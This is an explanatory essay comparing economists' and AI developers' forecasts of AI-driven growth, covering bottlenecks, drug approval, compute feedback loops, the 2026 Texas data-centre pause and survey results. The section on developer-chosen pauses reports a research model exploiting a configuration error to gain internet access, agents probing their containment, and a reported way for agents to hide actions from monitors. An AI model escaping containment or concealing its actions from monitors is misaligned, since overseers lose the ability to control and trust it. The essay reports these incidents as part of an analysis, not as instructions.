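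Bottlenecks alone don't lead to a figure as low as Cowen's half a percentage point a year. The Gradient cites the writers Matt Yglesias and Eli Dourado, who expect regulation and complex physical processes to hold AI back in housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up over a third of US GDP. If AI had no effect on that third but made the rest of the economy infinitely productive, output would rise by 60 per cent, according to Jones and Tonetti's formula with their elasticity of 0.3. Over 20 years, that would add 2.4 percentage points to annual growth, nearly five times Cowen's figure. For growth to rise by only half a point, AI would also have to spread slowly through industries that are free to use it.

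Cowen also argues from history. US growth has stayed close to 2 per cent in most years, through one major invention after another, and he advises against being confident in any forecast far from that. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what he would have told a farmer in 2000 BC who heard that growth would one day be ten or a hundred times as fast. Cowen answered that he and the farmer would have agreed it would take a long time. They would have been right for nearly 4,000 years, until growth did speed up. A long record of steady growth is a good reason to expect more of it next year, but it can't show what would end it.

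### Governments as users of AI

A government office can't buy software as freely as a company can. It usually has to invite competing bids, work within a budget that legislators set long before, and be ready to justify its decisions in court. It is also under less pressure to avoid delays, because people who need a building permit can't go to another planning office the way customers can leave an insurer that settles claims slowly.

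Cowen's own evidence is anecdotal. He would convince a doubter by taking him to a university faculty senate meeting. The Gradient gives better examples, though they concern older technology. Government agencies still ask people to write the same personal details on paper forms repeatedly. London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to at least partly replace them has existed for decades.

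How much AI could speed up a government office depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a building permit takes 200 days. The application waits 120 days for an official, who assesses it in five, and the law then gives neighbours 75 days to object. If AI does the assessments, the queue disappears too, and the permit takes 75 days. AI can't shorten the legal objection period. If the law also requires an official to read every file, much of the queue remains.

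AI can also lengthen the queue for planning permission by making it easier to write objections, which planning staff then have to answer. The journalist Callum Williams, quoted in The Gradient, points out that an opponent of a planning application can use GPT-4 to produce a well-written objection in five minutes.

Officials may also switch off automation. In the autumn of 2026, the governor of Texas halted environmental permits for data centres, but campaigners noticed that some were still going through. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the state's environmental agency suspended those permits, shut down its entire automated filing system and required paper applications for staff to review.

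### What intelligence can't speed up

Amodei accepts part of Cowen's case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs in millions of copies. He then asks how much it would gain from being smarter still. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and more intelligence likewise helps less when something else is scarce.

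Amodei lists five limits that could slow AI. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may be missing, as it is for particle physicists, who have more theories than their accelerators can test. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits restrict what people will do or allow, which he thinks has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts. Nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects these limits to slow AI a lot at first and less later, as it finds ways around them, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

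Amodei still predicts that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new method of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A few people make most of these discoveries, often later than they could have been made. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. This suggests to Amodei that talent was scarcer than equipment. But he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

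### How long a drug would take

Cowen and Amodei agree that approving a drug takes time, so their disagreement depends on how long it takes. The table uses round, invented figures for a drug that now takes 12 years from first idea to approval. The last row uses Amodei's estimate for a drug that works very well.

| Case | Research | Human trials | Review | Total | Full attempts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
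| Now | 4 years | 7 years | 1 year | 12 years | 0 |
| Instant research | 0 | 7 years | 1 year | 8 years | 1 |
| Instant research, trials twice as fast | 0 | 3.5 years | 1 year | 4.5 years | 2 |
| Amodei's estimate | – | – | – | about 1 year | 10 |

Making research instant, with no other change, would make the process only 1.5 times as fast. Amodei says developing a treatment takes "a few tries", each informed by the last. His forecast for medicine therefore depends on much faster trials as well as a brilliant AI biologist.

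He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Trials of more effective drugs do need fewer patients. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small benefit, of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs about 400 patients in each group. For a benefit four times as large, it needs about 25. Regulators also have a faster track for drugs with strong results, and they approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

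The Covid vaccines are a favourable example because governments paid for factories before the results were in, and the virus was infecting so many people that the trials soon produced results. A drug meant to prevent dementia in 20 years' time can't be tested in nine months unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei admits that drugs against ageing face this problem.

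Cowen's example also leaves out that the FDA can approve more drugs without working faster if the drugs that reach it are better. If better research raised the share of drugs that succeed in human trials from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines. Each would still take years to arrive, so a forecast for 2030 should follow Cowen more closely than a forecast for 2045.

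### The economic feedback loop

AI developers also wait for approvals, but mostly they wait for chips, buildings and electricity. Revenue from earlier models pays for some of these through the second feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues build on a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and three co-authors. They identify three channels and show that progress accelerates without outside help if the strengths of the channels add up to more than 1.

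| Channel | What happens | Rough strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software | More capable AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable | 0.56 |
| Revenue to training | More capable AI earns more money, which buys chips and data to train the next model | 0.48 |
| Revenue to research | More capable AI earns more money, which buys chips for experiments and AI researchers, which find better algorithms | 0.32 |

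Cunningham and colleagues have calibrated only the first channel. The other two figures apply their formula to numbers elsewhere in their paper and leave out data. If AI companies' revenue triples each year because their models gain 15 ECI points, each point raises revenue by about 7 per cent. A 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds 6.5 points, and multiplying the two gives 0.48 for the second channel. If chips make up two-thirds of research effort, the third channel is two-thirds as strong as the second.

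The total is about 1.4, so the whole system could accelerate even though the software channel alone could not. But the total depends heavily on two assumptions. If AI helps only with labour, which is a third of research costs, the software channel falls to 0.2 and the total to 1.0. Revenue also grows because customers find new uses for existing models. If better models also explain only half of revenue growth, the total falls to 0.6. The calculation still suggests that forecasters should not treat all growth in chips as independent of AI progress, since revenue from better models pays for some of it.

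A total above 1 does not measure speed, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic channels to be slower. A laboratory can use a better algorithm in its next experiment, perhaps the same day. But to turn a better model into more computing power, it has to sell the model, order chips, wait for a factory to make them and find a data centre with enough electricity. If that takes two years, even a strong economic channel will have little effect on a forecast about 2028.

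Investors shorten the wait by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, so the loop depends on what they expect as well as what customers buy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress still needs more computing power, even small obstacles to selling models will slow revenue and then the growth of computing power.

### Chips and capital

One company can usually buy more chips without much affecting their price, but a whole industry can't do so quickly, because new factories for chips and the memory they need take years to build. Money is also a limit. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the industry starts out spending $500 billion a year on computing, and the price of a given amount of computing falls by a third annually, spending has to rise 2.2-fold a year to keep the stock growing at that rate. After four years it would be $11.7 trillion a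 year, more than a third of US GDP.

For now the revenue channels are strong because AI companies are small compared with the economy. As their sales become a noticeable share of GDP, revenue can no longer triple every year unless GDP grows much faster too. Cunningham and colleagues describe reaching this limit as running "out of GDP". The limit doesn't rule out several more years of fast growth, and AI that made the economy much larger would push it back. But most executives still report no gain in productivity, so developers can't yet count on such growth in the economy.

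### The Texas pause

In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred new data centres from connecting to the state's grid until regulators had audited them, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90 per cent of those requests came from data centres. Abbott wanted to know how much power and water each project would use, who owned it and what public money it received.

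Developers will build far less than the 474 gigawatts requested. The chairman of the state's Public Utility Commission said in June that much of the demand would never come to Texas. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the requests in September. ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, totaling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 projects, totaling 302.2 gigawatts, from its first group study. But even the top tier would need power equal to nearly three-quarters of the state's peak demand.

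The audit also shows how long it can take a government to collect even basic information about data centres. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the commission had earlier asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 answered. After Abbott threatened to refuse connections, ERCOT had replies covering 93 per cent of 465 projects by 5 November, three months after the order.

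Abbott had added a halt on environmental permits in September, which ended by 16 November. As of 28 November there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT is due to report its findings by 10 December, and the commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. The pause could then become much longer. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. She has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

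New York also began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, and the board of Loudoun County in Virginia voted in September to pause new applications. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count showing that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Cancellations over the past three years total $85 billion.

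A pause on new connections slows growth but leaves existing data centres running. If a quarter of the computing power due to open worldwide in some year were planned for Texas, and all of it slipped to the following year, the world's total computing power would grow 2.7-fold that year instead of 3.3-fold. It would end the year about two months behind schedule. Projects that generate their own power are exempt, which would reduce the delay. SpaceX received an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre soon after the permit halt ended.

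### Pauses that developers chose

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in 2026. In August it said it had paused one kind of training on models intended for release, for two weeks, while it secured its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

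Together the two pauses lasted 25 days. At 15 ECI points a year, a complete stop of that length would set progress back by one point, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The actual loss was probably smaller, because other research could continue in August. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks could set it back by about three points at the company's recent pace, unless its other work made up for the delay.

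Pauses may get longer as models become better at escaping from the systems that contain them. OpenAI says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. But AI also shortened the September pause. Teams of agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted systems and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. The systems may still be insecure. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

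Unlike a single pause, Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses each frontier model to improve later ones adds a fixed delay to every cycle of the feedback loop. In the earlier example, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into 48 months. If each doubling needs a new model, the wait rules out an intelligence explosion in this strict sense, because no doubling can take less than 14 days. But it would do little to prevent a very fast acceleration, since the first 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, would still take only about 57 months.

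Governments could impose longer delays than companies choose. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration at first took a hands-off approach to AI but reacted to Claude Mythos with new policy. They take this as a reason to give political barriers more weight.

### Whether competition weakens the limits

Every pause gives rivals a chance to catch up, so companies have a reason to keep their pauses short. States and countries compete as well. A developer that can't connect to ERCOT's grid in Texas can build outside it, in El Paso or another state. A government that fears falling behind a rival may overrule local objections or approve drugs faster. Amodei suggests that AI could help create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy.

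Events in 2026 only partly support this reply. Restrictions spread from New York to Texas and Virginia within three months, when competition should have encouraged these places to stay open. Texas had courted data centres with tax breaks worth more than $1 billion a year, and less than a year before his order, Abbott had called the state the epicentre of AI in the United States. Its voters still elected a governor who promised to stop data centres. Rivalry between countries may be stronger than rivalry between states, because a national government has military reasons to want the best AI. But a government can only change rules. It can't make cells divide faster, and a new chip factory still takes years to build.

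The other reply is that AI research needs few permits. A laboratory can try a new algorithm without asking a regulator, whereas a drugmaker needs permission to try a new drug on people. The software channel is therefore the hardest part of the loop for government to slow, and it could keep running on existing chips through a long moratorium on new data centres. How far it would get depends on whether better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. If they can't, a state that refuses to connect new data centres to the grid is also limiting research, though with a delay.

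Governments may also be slow to notice an acceleration that happens in software. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will happen almost entirely out of public view, and compares the public to a bystander who can't tell a car doing 200 miles an hour from one doing 300. Texans turned against data centres because they worried about their water, air and the reliability of their electricity, but faster research in a data centre that already has its power connection would not alert them in this way.

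## Why economists and AI developers forecast different speeds

Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, as AI Frontiers reported in May 2026. AI developers usually predict what their systems will be able to do, rather than economic growth, so a fair comparison requires asking economists and developers the same questions. Two surveys come close to this.

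The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research) and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Everyone gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast the economy in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost, and can finish years of research in months or even days.

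METR (2025) ran a much smaller pilot study with the same institute. Eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. METR defined this as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The table below combines these survey results with individual forecasts. They include a 2025 warning by Amodei and a forecast by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who in 2024 reviewed the arguments for explosive economic growth.

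| Forecaster | Quantity | Date | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model trains its successor alone | End of 2027; end of 2028 | 30%; 60% | None |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | A target, with no probability | OpenAI can do it safely |
| Amodei | Unemployment of 10–20% | About 2030 | "Could" happen | None |
| METR's AI forecasters | Threefold acceleration | Before 2029 | 20% | None |
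| METR's superforecasters | Threefold acceleration | Before 2029 | 8% | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's economists | Rapid AI progress | 2030 | 14% | None |
| The same economists | Yearly US GDP growth | 2045–49 | 2.5%; 3.5% | None; rapid AI progress |
| The institute's AI experts | Yearly US GDP growth | 2045–49 | 3.0%; 5.3% | None; rapid AI progress |
| Acemoglu | Total gain in productivity | Ten years from 2024 | Under 0.7% | Firms automate about 5% of tasks |
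| Cowen | Addition to yearly growth | None | 0.5 points | Institutions adapt slowly |
| Korinek | Yearly GDP growth | None | Up to 18% | AI can do nearly all human work |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive growth | 2100 | About 50% | AI can broadly replace human labour |

Many of these forecasts don't contradict one another. OpenAI could reach its target in March 2028 and Clark's forecast could still prove wrong nine months later, because he predicts an AI researcher that works without the human supervisors OpenAI's would have. An economist could also accept Clark's 60 per cent estimate while giving the rapid-progress scenario only a 14 per cent chance, since that scenario includes robots that can work in any home or factory.

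Comparing growth forecasts directly can mislead when they cover different periods or make different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu's figure of 0.71 per cent is a total for ten years, while Korinek's 18 per cent is for a single year, so the yearly difference is about 250-fold, not the 25-fold that AI Frontiers describes. Korinek's figure also describes what might follow if AI could do nearly everything, and is not a prediction that this will happen within the decade.

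Economists and AI developers disagree more clearly about unemployment. Amodei warned of 10 to 20 per cent within five years, whereas the economists expected 5 per cent in 2030, and only 6 per cent if AI progress was rapid.

### Agreement about research, disagreement about its effects

The two groups in METR's pilot made fairly similar forecasts about AI research. The AI forecasters put the chance of a threefold acceleration at 20 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 8 per cent. When METR asked them to assume that AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, their estimates rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent. So most of their disagreement had been about whether AI would become that good at research.

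The AI forecasters and superforecasters were much further apart on the consequences. METR asked them how likely four extreme events were, including a doubling of the world's energy consumption in a single year and a disaster on the scale of Covid. For all four, the AI forecasters' median estimate was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, because both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. If both had tripled their estimates, for example, 18 per cent would have become 54 per cent and 0.5 per cent would have become 1.5 per cent.

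Part of this gap may come from how the two groups understood the question. The AI forecasters generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. There were only 18 participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so a few more people could have moved the medians a lot.

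The larger survey found a similar pattern among economists. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about four-fifths of the spread in their forecasts of GDP growth for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given AI scenario accounted for 16 per cent, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3 per cent.

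Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He was trying to explain the gap between economists and people who think rapid progress is likely. The institute's breakdown can't fully refute him, because it compares economists with one another, and their views on AI were fairly similar, with half of them putting the chance of rapid progress between about 7 and 20 per cent.

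If economists were persuaded that rapid AI progress was certain, their median forecast of growth in the late 2040s would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent. AI experts who assumed the same scenario forecast 5.3 per cent. Agreement about AI progress would therefore remove only 1.0 of the 2.8 percentage points between 2.5 and 5.3 per cent. The other 1.8 points come from different expectations of what such AI would do to the economy.

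The institute found more evidence for this in its regular expert panel. In February 2026, panel members thought rapid progress more likely than respondents to the main survey had, but their economic forecasts were similar. Cunningham may still be right about the most optimistic developers. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so an AI expert who forecasts 5.3 per cent may be imagining much more capable AI than an economist who forecasts 3.5 per cent.

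The economists also expect a larger change than their 3.5 per cent growth forecast suggests. If AI progress is rapid, they expect output per hour of work to grow by 4 per cent a year by 2050, about twice the recent rate. They expect GDP to grow more slowly than that because the share of adults working or seeking work would fall from 62 to 55 per cent. Some considered social unrest or war, which would also lower growth. Some of the respondents who forecast the fastest growth for 2030 doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure in such a changed world.

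### Recent AI trends and two centuries of growth

Forecasters also rely on different historical evidence. The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing to the long delays before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Clark points to the rapid rise in AI test scores. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published research, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, it rose from 16.9 to 64.4 per cent in 16 months. Clark accepts that every such test has flaws and bases his forecast on the pattern across them.

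Since 2022, AI progress and US GDP have each roughly followed their own past trend, but it would have been a mistake to infer one from the other. By Clark's figures, METR's time horizon grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in 2026, a 1,440-fold increase, or a doubling every four to five months. At its recent average rate of 2.4 per cent a year, the US economy grows by 10 per cent over four years.

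Each history leaves out something important. Economists have two centuries of data on earlier technologies, but none on a technology that does research itself. AI Frontiers explains that earlier inventions made countries permanently richer without making growth permanently faster, partly because new ideas still depended on the number of human researchers. AI might remove that limit, but data on earlier inventions can't show whether it will.

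Clark's tests mostly measure work that somebody already knows how to score. He gave 30 per cent for 2027 and 60 per cent for 2028 because he thinks AI research needs some creativity, and in May 2026 he saw little of it in AI systems. In one of his examples, mathematicians directed a Gemini model at around 700 open problems, obtained 13 solutions and found one of them interesting. AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so this reason to expect a delay is now weaker. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, and Clark warns that it may be an exception.

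A forecaster can use both histories. Recent AI trends are the better guide to what models will do over the next year or two, because the same companies are still using much the same methods. For estimating how long a hospital will take to reorganise, the history of earlier technologies is more useful. That history is less useful for a forecast of 2050, because by then AI may have changed how fast hospitals can reorganise.

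### How long the bottlenecks last

AI developers also expect bottlenecks. Clark expects a version of Amdahl's law for the economy, in which AI speeds up digital work and slow steps such as drug trials become bottlenecks. OpenAI says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort, and that computing power may matter more as other limits fall. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow to act.

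The two groups differ more on how long these limits will last. Acemoglu, unlike Korinek, expects AI to remain largely unable to do hard tasks for a decade. To see how much the timing matters, suppose an economy grows by 2 per cent a year while the limits last and by 10 per cent a year afterwards. The table shows its size compared with 2026.

| How long the bottlenecks last | Size in 2036 | Size in 2050 |
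|---|---|---|
| Permanently | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 20 years | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 years | 1.2 times | 4.6 times |

A forecast for 2050 that assumes the bottlenecks will last 20 years is closer to one that assumes they are permanent than to one that assumes they will last ten. GDP in 2036 would not show which assumption was right, because all three forecasts give the same figure for that year, so the evidence would have to come from the bottlenecks themselves. AI Frontiers suggests checking whether AI adoption spreads into regulated industries such as health care, and whether wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain. Patents per dollar of research spending should also begin to rise if AI is automating research.

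### What people inside the laboratories see

Developers might be right because they have evidence that economists lack. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine from universities. All the interviewees knew the subject well, so differences between the groups can't come from economists misunderstanding AI.

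The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce an idea that changed the field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. A former company researcher said that people inside had spent years hearing arguments that progress would not continue, and that these arguments "just turned out to be false".

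That experience is evidence, but it doesn't explain most of the gap. Clark says he relied mainly on public information. Tadepalli, an economist, examined public data and came to accept METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. METR's researchers did see private evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted, and they reached a conclusion about AI progress that surprised them. So access to private evidence probably matters for judging how fast the newest models are improving. It matters much less for judging how soon insurers, schools and planning offices will change, because AI developers know no more about those institutions than economists do.

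Outsiders could find it harder to learn what is happening inside AI laboratories. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected companies to release them. A common reason for expecting internal use was the cost of computing power. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries, so selling it to customers would be a poor use of it. If companies did keep their best models, evidence available only inside those companies would become more valuable, and AI research would affect the rest of the economy later.

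### Incentives and who joins each group

Sceptics interviewed by Field and colleagues said AI companies exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics described pressure in the other direction. One said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said that researchers who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the idea.

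Commercial motives can push a company's forecasts down as well as up. METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated how much the company's progress had sped up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, so the company had a reason to report a low number in its risk report, even though it also had a reason to describe fast progress to investors. Readers would need to know whom a company is addressing before deciding whether to adjust its claims up or down.

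Economists have little to gain from accuracy in a survey either. The Forecasting Research Institute paid them by the hour and gave prizes for the best explanations, not the most accurate forecasts. A professor who wrongly predicts 2.5 per cent growth has little to lose, because most colleagues will have made the same mistake.

People also choose which group to join. Interviewees said that "deep believers" in fast progress tend to leave universities for AI companies. They would then agree with their new colleagues even if nothing they saw there changed their minds. Both surveys may also be skewed because the people who agreed to take part may hold different views from those who didn't. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, and the institute contacted 4,866 experts to get 121 economists and AI experts.

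The four former company researchers help separate these explanations, because they have seen a laboratory from the inside but no longer depend on one for their salary. They should agree with current employees if evidence explains the whole disagreement, and be closer to academics if salaries do. Their views were mixed. Four people are too few to settle the matter, especially since some may have left because they disagreed, or may still own shares. Recording researchers' forecasts before they join a company and again a year later would be more informative. A change of mind after joining could come from evidence, colleagues or pay, but not from selection.

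The interviews have other weaknesses. Field devised the categories alone, and the interviewees' positions were sorted into some of them by Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. The interviews also took place before most of 2026's improvement in coding agents, so some of the academics may have changed their minds.

### Disagreement within each camp

Economists built many of the models that developers cite. Aghion and his co-authors worked out how automation could make growth explode, and the economists Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they could not rule out a rapid acceleration. Estimates that assume AI does not speed up AI research also vary widely. Acemoglu's forecast comes to about 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year, while the OECD expects 0.4 to 1.3 points in countries with high exposure to AI. The two measure productivity differently, but this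 explains only a small part of the gap.

The economists in the institute's survey were relatively optimistic about growth. They forecast 2.5 per cent for 2025 to 2029, higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the institute compared it with, most of which were close to 2 per cent.

AI researchers disagree among themselves just as much. Lambert expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential, and Field and colleagues heard technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of their 25 interviews. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself. One company scientist thought self-improvement was already happening and would remain gradual, while one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, the median respondent expected AI to outperform people at all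 tasks by 2047. Outperforming people at all tasks is a much higher bar than Clark's, and the answers predate coding agents, but they don't suggest that most researchers shared the forecasts for 2028.

The AI experts in the institute's survey gave the same forecast for 2025 to 2029 as the economists, 2.5 per cent a year. So the widest gap is between a few prominent developers and nearly everyone the institute surveyed, including people who work at AI companies. The institute combined industry and policy staff in most of its results, so company employees alone may have been more optimistic. The survey also took about eight hours, and the employees who believe most strongly in fast progress may have been too busy to take it.

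### Forecasts that have come due

In at least one case, economists and AI researchers forecast nearly the same result, and both were wrong. Before METR published its first trial with software developers, economics experts predicted that AI would cut task time by 39 per cent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

OpenAI has a better record on its own research. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI systems would reach the level of a research intern by September 2026, as The Information reported at the time. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had succeeded, but it had written the definition and judged the result itself. In over half of the cases where its agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once. The company delivered a useful assistant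 on time, but the assistant could not work reliably alone. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

AI researchers have also been wrong about jobs, as Geoffrey Hinton was about radiologists. He was largely right that software would get better at reading scans, but he misjudged what hospitals would do with it, which is the kind of mistake economists warn about.

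The economists' own forecasts are harder to score. In May 2026 AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, because AI had not visibly changed wage gaps or patents per researcher. US growth had also stayed near its old rate. But the developers who expect a transformation mostly date it to 2027 or later, so normal growth until now counts only slightly against them.

Some forecasts will reach their target dates without a clear result. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it reasonable to expect a time horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's tests can't reliably measure time horizons much beyond 16 hours, so her forecast could be right without anyone being able to confirm it.

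METR's question about a threefold acceleration is more precise, but the answer depends on the baseline. Before April 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year, so a threefold acceleration would mean 24 points a year. Anthropic's models have recently improved by 29 points a year and would meet the condition if they kept up that pace for two years. If the baseline is instead twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, equivalent to about 16 points a year, a threefold acceleration would mean almost 49. Both calculations assume that Anthropic's version of the index is equivalent to Epoch's and that one company can represent the field. Under METR's definition, a panel of experts would decide whether the acceleration had occurred.

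### Fast research and slow adoption

A reader who accepts the developers' view of AI research and the economists' view of adoption can work out what to expect from each.

For capability, she starts with the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 and assumes that it keeps doubling every four months. By the end of 2028 it would reach roughly 4,300 hours, or two years of full-time work. If it doubled only every seven months, it would reach about 350 hours, or two months of work. In either case, the model would still fail at half the tasks of that length. She can also accept Clark's 60 per cent, which is consistent with her view of adoption. If companies keep their best models for research, she should expect customers to have weaker ones.

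For GDP, she needs to know how much more of the economy's work uses AI each year and how much AI saves on that work. Multiplying the two gives a rough yearly gain. The institute's economists expect the share of working hours in which people use generative AI to rise from 3.35 per cent in 2024 to 10.1 per cent in 2030, or by about 1.1 points a year. If AI progress is rapid, they expect it to reach 24.2 per cent, a rise of about 3.5 points a year. The entries in the table are percentage points added to yearly growth. The savings and the last row are assumptions.

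| Yearly rise in share of work using AI | AI saves 30% of cost | AI saves 60% | AI does the work free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 3.5 points | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 points | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

In this table, better AI moves her to the right and faster adoption moves her down. Since she expects slow adoption, she stays in the top row. She should still add a little to her growth forecast for firms that already use AI, because better models will save them more. If AI already covers 5 per cent of the economy's work and the saving on that work rises from 30 to 60 per cent over five years, annual growth will be another 0.3 percentage points higher over that period.

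If the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, she should therefore expect growth of about 2.3 to 3 per cent a year until 2030. The economy would then be 1 to 4 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Her forecast is close to those of Cowen and the surveyed economists, even though she expects AI systems that can do years of research work. The method is reliable only for small changes, so the largest figures in the table are very rough.

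She should be much less confident about the 2040s. Computers took about 20 years to raise productivity, and AI will have had that long by 2046. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' own range for growth in the late 2040s is 1 to 7 per cent a year, and she has little reason to choose a narrower one. Until then, she would learn more about growth from adoption figures than from test scores. If AI cuts the cost of the work it does by 30 per cent, tripling the pace of adoption would add about as much to growth as making that work free at the current pace.
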